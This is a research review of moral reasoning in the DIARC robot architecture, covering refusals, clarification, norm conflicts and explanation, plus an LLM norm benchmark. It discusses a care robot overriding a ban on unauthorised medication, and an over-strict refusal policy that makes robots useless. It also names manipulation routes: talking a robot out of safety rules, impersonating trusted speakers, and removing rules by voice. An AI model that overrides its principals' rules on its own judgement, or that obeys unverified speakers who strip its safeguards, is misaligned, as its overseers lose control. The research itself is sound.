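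Here the robot gives only the last step of its reasoning. Scheutz and colleagues left out the intermediate steps to keep the answer short, following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to say no more than necessary. They say the robot could supply the missing steps if asked. But the short answer is less useful than the one about the mug. It leaves out that the raised arms are part of the problem, so the person would need to ask again to learn that lowering the arms might help.

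The knife rule also covers only what its designers wrote down in advance: a knife, raised arms and a person in front. Scheutz and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are very limited, and call the general problem "AI-hard", meaning that a full solution would require something like human-level intelligence. A robot would have to consider long-term effects, risks to people not directly involved, and the different ways an action could turn out. It could simulate the action first, but people usually want an instruction carried out immediately. The researchers suggest that when time is short, the robot either refuse if there is any chance of a violation or say that it has not had time to consider everything. The first policy would make the robot safe but often useless, since almost any action has some chance of causing harm.

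### Missing abilities and untrusted speakers

In the capability case, a person asks a robot with a mobile base and no legs to do a squat, and it says that it does not know how. The person teaches it the four moves, as in the earlier squat lesson, and asks again. The robot goes through the new script step by step, finds a step it cannot perform, and answers that it does not know how to crouch down, although the real obstacle is its body. This answer might lead the person to try teaching it to crouch, which could never work. If the robot's database had contained the fact that it could not crouch, it would have said so. An explanation can therefore accurately reflect the robot's knowledge and still give the wrong reason why the robot cannot do something.

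In the obligation case, a person tells the robot to walk backward. The action requires either rear sensors or a belief that the area behind is safe. The robot has neither, and refuses because it has no rear sensors. When the person says that the area is safe, the robot refuses again because it does not trust the speaker. It accepts a claim it cannot verify only if it trusts the person making it. The Nao at the table edge had no such test and accepted a stranger's word as readily as a colleague's, so anyone could talk it out of a safety rule by saying that the danger had gone.

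The test also creates a new problem, because the 2022 system would answer an untrusted speaker who asked whom it trusts. Scheutz and colleagues warn that someone could then imitate a trusted person's voice or obtain their login details. They say the robot will need explicit rules about what to tell whom and in how much detail, which will require further work.

### When a clarifying question sounds like consent

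These checks work only if they happen before the robot speaks. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) identifies a case in which they happened too late. When a phrase could refer to several things, DIARC's language components asked the speaker which one they meant before any moral reasoning had taken place. If a person told the robot to punch the student, and there were two students, the robot would ask, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" This question suggested that it was willing to punch one of them. The robot would refuse once the person had chosen, but refusing to punch Alice would leave open whether it would punch Bob.

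Jackson and Williams, of the Colorado School of Mines, cite earlier studies in which such questions made observers more likely to think the robot would consider the act permissible and led them to judge the act itself more permissible.

Their solution was to check every interpretation first. The system makes a temporary copy of the robot's knowledge and of the state of the world, and simulates each possible meaning in it. It sorts the meanings into those the robot could and may carry out and those it could not or may not. What happens next depends on how many acceptable meanings remain:

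- If there are none, the robot explains why it rejects each one.
- If there is one, the robot says that it assumes the speaker meant this, and starts the task.
- If there are several, the robot asks the speaker to choose among those only.

Jackson and Williams implemented this in DIARC and demonstrated it on a simulated robot with two notebooks, two vases and a mug. The robot had rules against destroying anything and against getting the fragile vase. When told to get the notebook, it asked which one. When told to destroy the notebook, it refused to destroy either one. When told to get the vase, it said it assumed the person meant the plastic one and explained why it could not get the fragile one.

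This assumption may be wrong, for example if there is a third vase that the robot cannot see. But it cannot lead the robot to break one of its rules, even if the speaker has bad intentions, because the simulation has already checked the action. Jackson and Williams suggest asking for confirmation where a mistake would have serious consequences. They also note that a sentence like "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands of meanings, too many to simulate or list.

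To test how people would respond, the researchers showed online participants one of two videos in which a man asks a Pepper robot to steal a cash box. In one, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it cannot steal either because stealing is forbidden. The researchers scripted the scenes because they could not ethically have participants make a request they considered immoral, but the robot's final lines were what the old and new systems produced. They analysed answers from 80 people.

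The results are Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are if the predicted difference exists than if it does not. Participants who saw the refusal rated the robot as more intelligent (797.6) and its response as more appropriate (7,691.4). They were less likely to think that the robot considered the theft permissible (12,924.4), and less inclined to consider it permissible themselves (18.7). The evidence for the last result is the weakest, but that result is the most important because it concerns the robot's influence on people's own judgement. The experiment supports checking before asking, but it compared a question with an outright refusal, so it provides little evidence about how people would react when the robot guesses which permissible meaning they had in mind.

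### How people respond when a robot objects

A refusal is of limited use if people repeat the instruction until the robot complies. The lab investigated this in experiments in which a human operator controlled the robot. Briggs and colleagues state in their 2021 review that these robots did no moral reasoning. The experiments therefore show how people react to objections, but not whether DIARC can decide when to object.

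The participants believed they were testing a speech interface. Each watched a Nao finish building a red tower of drinks cans and express pride in it. They then had to order the robot to knock down at least one of three towers, and the experimenters told them that more was better. If they chose the red tower, the robot objected that it had just built that tower. At the second command it pleaded that it had worked hard, and at the third it knelt and sobbed. It obeyed the fourth. In the first experiment, about half the participants spared the red tower when the robot protested, but nobody spared it when the robot did not. The effect was similar in later versions, both when a different robot had built the tower and when the robot was not humanoid.

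In *When Robots Object* (2015), Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz compared spoken protests with text on a laptop screen to test whether people had responded to the voice rather than to the objection. They recruited 53 students and discarded 11 sessions because of technical faults, which left 21 in each group.

| Form of protest | Knocked down the red tower | Spared it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 13 | 8 |
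| Written | 10 | 11 |

The difference is not statistically significant (p = .536), and the groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers conclude from a second analysis that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, although the counts differ in the opposite direction. The safer conclusion is that written protests can work too. Participants' explanations differed more clearly. Of those who gave a reason, four of six in the spoken group mentioned the robot's emotional display, while ten of eleven in the written group mentioned its reluctance.

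Both groups saw the same objections, so the experiment cannot show how much the stated reason contributed. The robot in the experiment also appealed to sympathy, whereas the robots with the mug and the knife cited a rule. Someone who spares a tower to avoid upsetting a robot may be less persuaded by a statement about property. Also, only a few cans were at stake.

The wording of a refusal also affects how people judge the robot. In an experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe in their 2021 review, 58 online participants watched videos of a Pepper robot responding to improper requests during a board game. One player asked it either for a hint or to check an absent player's wallet for money. The robot responded with a polite question, such as whether the player was sure they should be asking, or with a rebuke that called the request wrong. Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for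 the hint request and liked the robot less after it. They found the question somewhat too mild for the wallet request, but it did not clearly make them like the robot less. The milder wording therefore seems better when a robot is unsure how serious a request is, at least if the aim is to remain likeable.

A follow-up with 118 participants varied the apparent gender of the robot and of the person making the request. After a strong refusal, men liked a male-presenting robot more and a female-presenting one less. People can therefore react differently to the same sentence depending on the voice and appearance designers give the robot, and DIARC's rules for deriving a reason don't account for either.

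## Choosing when norms conflict: the care robot and the shopping robot

Refusing an instruction doesn't always keep a robot within its norms, because doing nothing can also break one. *Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle, 2014) describes such a case. A robot cares for a largely immobile person at home. It must keep the person's pain as low as possible and get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the person is in excruciating pain. The robot offers to help them find a more comfortable position, but they ask for pain medication. The robot repeatedly tries and fails to reach the supervisor, perhaps because the wireless connection is down. It knows that the medication would do no harm.

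### Why the two obligations conflict

Scheutz and Malle write the case in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, where O means "it is obligatory that". In simplified notation, the robot has two rules:

¬permission ⇒ O ¬give

inPain ⇒ O give

The person is in pain and the robot has no permission to give medication, so one rule requires the robot to give it and the other forbids it. This is a moral dilemma, in which an agent has two obligations and cannot meet both.

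A conflict like this can make a logical reasoner useless. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, point out that in standard deontic logic a single conflict makes everything obligatory, so the care robot could derive a duty to break the windows. Logicians can prevent this only by weakening a principle that otherwise seems self-evident, such as "ought implies can".

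Scheutz and Malle suggest that the robot could use that principle to escape the dilemma. On this argument, the robot has no duty to obtain permission because it cannot obtain it, and so it may also drop the ban on giving medication without permission. The last step does not follow. The robot can still obey the ban by withholding the medication, and a hospital might want the ban most when nobody is available to ask. The principle frees the robot from having to call the supervisor again, but it does not resolve the dilemma.

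Scheutz's chapter on the same case, *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, considers some simpler solutions. A list of forbidden actions would stop the robot from giving the medication, but the robot would then do nothing. If the list also forbids inaction, the robot has no permitted option. It could then pick the action with the highest utility, a score for how good the outcome is, but practical concerns would distort the choice. For example, a robot that finds a badly wounded person might carry them to hospital or merely call for help, depending on how much energy carrying them would take.

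### Overriding a forbidden action

Scheutz and Malle began building a procedure for such cases into DIARC's Goal Manager, which they call the Action Manager. Each action script receives a set of forbidden actions when it starts, so the set can vary with the context. The Goal Manager checks every step against this set. If a step is forbidden, the Goal Manager searches for a permitted alternative and may request a new plan from the task planner. If the search fails, the robot's moral reasoner, if it has one, determines whether to override the ban, for example because not acting would be worse. After an override, the robot performs the action, which stays in the forbidden set. Without one, the script fails.

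The Goal Manager also stores a trace of the whole run, including where it generated alternatives and where the moral reasoner proposed an override. The care robot could later use the trace to tell the supervisor that it had found no permitted way to relieve the pain.

The moral reasoner is the hard part, and Scheutz and Malle do not specify how it would compare the two wrongs. A robot without a moral reasoner would leave the person in pain, because the procedure does not let it break the ban but does let it fail to relieve pain.

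A second extension lets designers forbid states as well as actions, since it is often easier to name a bad state than to list every action that could lead to it. This makes checking much harder. The robot can look up an action in a finite list, but a state that is not on the list may still imply one that is. A locked front door, for instance, may mean that the person cannot escape a fire. The robot therefore has to try to derive each forbidden state from its goal state. If no derivation exists, the search may never end, and the robot cannot tell whether to stop or keep searching. A time limit would guarantee an answer, but the robot might then miss a violation that a longer search would have found. In 2014, Scheutz and Malle did not know how best to set such a limit.

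A year later, *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) presented a first attempt at an execution system along these lines. The system can detect some norm violations and consult an ethical reasoner in a dilemma. It also tracks resulting states that might have violated a norm, so that the robot can justify them afterwards.

### Weighing norms when outcomes are uncertain

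Kasenberg and Scheutz offer a way to compare violations. They write each norm as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about time, and give it a weight that reflects its importance. LTL adds four operators to ordinary logic:

- X φ: φ holds at the next time step.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later time.
- G φ: φ holds now and at all later times.
- φ U ψ: φ holds until ψ does.

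The planner also needs a model of the world called a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. It turns every norm into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of whether events so far are consistent with the norm. At each time step, the robot chooses an action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. When it suspends a norm, the automaton ignores that time step and the robot incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. The total is

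violation cost = Σₜ γᵗ × (sum of the weights of all norms suspended at step t)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count for less and the total stays finite. The planner then computes the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the lowest expected total. The total excludes energy use and other everyday considerations. A separate algorithm could consider them when choosing among the actions that the norms leave open, so they would not determine whether the robot carries the wounded person.

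The care robot can serve as an example, with numbers invented for illustration. It has two norms:

G (give ⇒ permission), weight 30

G ¬inPain, weight 10

Suppose the medication works at once and there is no discounting. Giving it now suspends the first norm for one step, for a penalty of 30. Waiting suspends the second norm, for a penalty of 10 at every step until the supervisor answers. If the chance of an answer is 1 in 4 per step, the wait lasts four steps on average and the expected penalty is 4 × 10 = 40, so the robot should give the medication. If the chance is 1 in 2, the expected penalty for waiting is only 20, so the robot should wait. The right choice depends on the state of the network as well as on the norms.

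Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shared two rooms with a simulated person. The robot had up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and do not let people get injured (40,000). The discount factor was 0.99.

| Situation | Violation costs | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
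| The person keeps making messes | Some violation is unavoidable | Cleaned as long as it could, then recharged |
| A puddle would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps | Wait: 2.97; vacuum: 200 | Waited, and cleaned the other room if necessary |
| There is broken glass, and the robot cannot warn the person | Ignore it for one step: at least 5,001; vacuum: 200 | Vacuumed up the glass, damaging itself |
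| There is broken glass, and the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | Warn and leave the glass: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | Interrupted the call and left the glass |

The choices look sensible, but the last one depends on the discount factor, here 0.99. Of the warning's total of 103.96, 100 comes from never having clean rooms again, calculated as 1 / (1 − 0.99). With a discount factor of 0.995, the warning's total would be about 204, and the robot would damage itself to remove the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less at all.

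The method also scales badly. Four norms give 16 combinations of kept and suspended norms at every step, and 20 would give over a million. The planner also needs the probability of every outcome in advance, which a robot in a real home would rarely have.

### Inferring the weights from behaviour

The researchers set the weights in the vacuum test by hand. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz) presents an algorithm that computes them from observed behaviour instead. According to *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018), the algorithm starts with a set of norms and a record of an agent's behaviour, then looks for the weights whose best policy comes closest to the observed one. It compares the two using relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

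The care example shows how an observer can infer the weights of norms from behaviour. Suppose a nurse waits when the chance of reaching the supervisor is 1 in 2 per step, but gives the medication when it is 1 in 4. Then the nurse must consider one breach of the permission rule worse than two steps of pain but not as bad as four. The observer could not infer this ratio from situations without a conflict, because the nurse could obey both norms whatever their weights.

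Kasenberg also describes an algorithm that infers the norms themselves. It prefers short formulas that fit the observed behaviour much better than random behaviour, and it found norms that explained the observations in several simple domains. Both algorithms learn what people do, which may not be what they should do. If nurses on a busy ward routinely skip the call to the supervisor, a robot that learns from them will give the permission rule a low weight.

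### Asking the shopping robot why

People may also want to know why a robot broke one norm and not another. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (2019), use the example of a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them, but it could walk out with both. For each object o, it has two rules:

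G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

F (leave ∧ holding(o))

The first rule forbids shoplifting, and the second requires the robot to leave with everything. How serious a violation is depends on how many objects the rule is broken for. Each rule has a weight and a priority, because with weights alone, enough minor violations could outweigh a grave one. Weights settle trade-offs between rules of equal priority, but avoiding lower-priority violations, however many, never justifies a higher-priority one. The ban on shoplifting has the higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

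*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) describes how the system answers a "why" question. It first checks whether the premise is true. If someone asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses. If the premise is true, the system looks for courses of action that would have made it false. If there are none, the robot says so, for example by replying that it was impossible to buy everything, though it cannot yet add that it lacked the money. Otherwise, the system picks the alternative that best satisfies the rules and compares it with what the robot did.

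For example, a person can ask why the robot did not leave the store with everything. The robot answers that it could have done so, "but that would have broken more important rules." If the person asks how, it describes picking up both items, paying for the watch and leaving. It can also explain that taking the glasses without paying is worse than leaving without the watch. The choice of which item to buy was arbitrary, so when asked why it bought the glasses, the robot gives no reason for preferring them. It says that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking more important rules.

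The planner chose its course because no alternative satisfied the rules better, so these answers reflect the actual decision. The robot that refused to hand over Ravenna's mug could explain its refusal by citing a single rule, but a robot that has broken a rule also has to show that the alternative was worse.

In the 2021 version, people can also change the rules by talking to the robot. "You must not leave the store" adds a rule, and "You may leave the store" removes it. A person can also test a change first by having the robot suppose, for example, that it doesn't have to leave with everything. The robot then reports that it would simply have left the store and broken no rules. Saying "Make it so" makes the change permanent. The sample dialogues include no check on who is speaking. A shop robot would need one, because otherwise a thief could remove the rule against shoplifting.

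Only parts of this work ran within DIARC. Scheutz and Malle modified DIARC's own Goal Manager, but Kasenberg and Scheutz ran the vacuum test in a separate Java planning library. Arnold and colleagues connected the later planner and its explanations to DIARC's language components through a new component, which contains a simulated shop. No physical robot did any shopping. The explanation method assumes that every action has a single, known result and that the robot can observe everything relevant, so unlike the vacuum planner, it cannot handle uncertainty. Arnold and colleagues say that a physical robot would require dropping these assumptions. Blake Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, instead combined DIARC with a place recognition module and other parts. They wanted robots to detect norm violations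 in their plans and refuse to carry those plans out.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the explanations on 89 online participants, who read five short transcripts and rated the robot on three five-point scales. One group read the system's actual answers. A second read vague statements, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules. A third read the same content as the first, but with the formulas translated word for word. The first group was more likely than either of the others to say they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions (p ≤ .001 for each comparison).

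The results for trust are weaker. Participants trusted the robot to obey norms more than those who read the literal translations did (p = .004), but the difference from the vague version was not statistically significant (p = .060). Kasenberg and colleagues still describe their trust hypothesis as confirmed for both comparisons. The ratings also measure whether people felt they understood the robot, but the experiment did not test whether they could predict its next action.

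### Written norms and the judgement of language models

In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Scheutz argues that robots need built-in safeguards based on norms. He prefers "norm alignment" to the usual term "value alignment" because machines have no values. He says that opening an umbrella in a meeting would clearly break a social norm but violate nobody's values. He would start with the law and broad principles such as not killing, not stealing and being polite, and then have robots adapt to local customs.

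Scheutz has also patented a safeguard that copies the robot's system and tests the copy's behaviour in simulation. If the copy fails, the safeguard can override the robot's intended action or shut the robot down. Such a test could catch consequences that a list of forbidden actions would miss, but only those that the simulation reproduces and the norms cover. Scheutz doubts that LLMs can provide the same assurance, because they produce what is likely, which is not necessarily true. For example, ChatGPT once credited him with a plausible-sounding book he never wrote.

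*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether LLMs know everyday norms well enough to apply them, using requests that are ambiguous without a norm. For example, someone serving drinks who asks for "the mug" probably means the clean one, but someone washing up probably means a dirty one. The researchers wrote 120 scenes, showed them to 210 people, and kept the 51 in which the expected object received the most votes or tied for the most. They then varied the objects and settings automatically to produce 9,000 questions, which twelve models answered under three conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

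| Model | Scene in words | Plus a formal description | Plus a list of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |

Across all twelve models, listing the norms raised the average score from about 44% to 70.5%. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lack knowledge of implicit norms but can mostly follow stated ones. The second conclusion is better supported. People also disagreed about many of the scenes. Even in the 51 scenes that the researchers kept, only 31–65% of participants, depending on the norm, chose the expected object and nothing else. These figures are not directly comparable with the models' scores because participants could select several objects, but a model score of 57% is not clearly worse than human performance. The models also date from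 2024 and 2025, so their scores without the list are weak evidence of what current models know.

GPT-4.1's near-perfect score supports writing norms down, as DIARC's designers do, even if an LLM then interprets them. It is weaker evidence for DIARC's logic-based reasoning, since this model needed only a list of norms in its prompt. The list also made norm conflicts, which appear in two of the test's nine question categories, easier to resolve because it ranked the norms, for example by putting hazards before dirty items. Without the list, the models had to infer which norm mattered more. The care robot has no such ranking of pain relief and permission.
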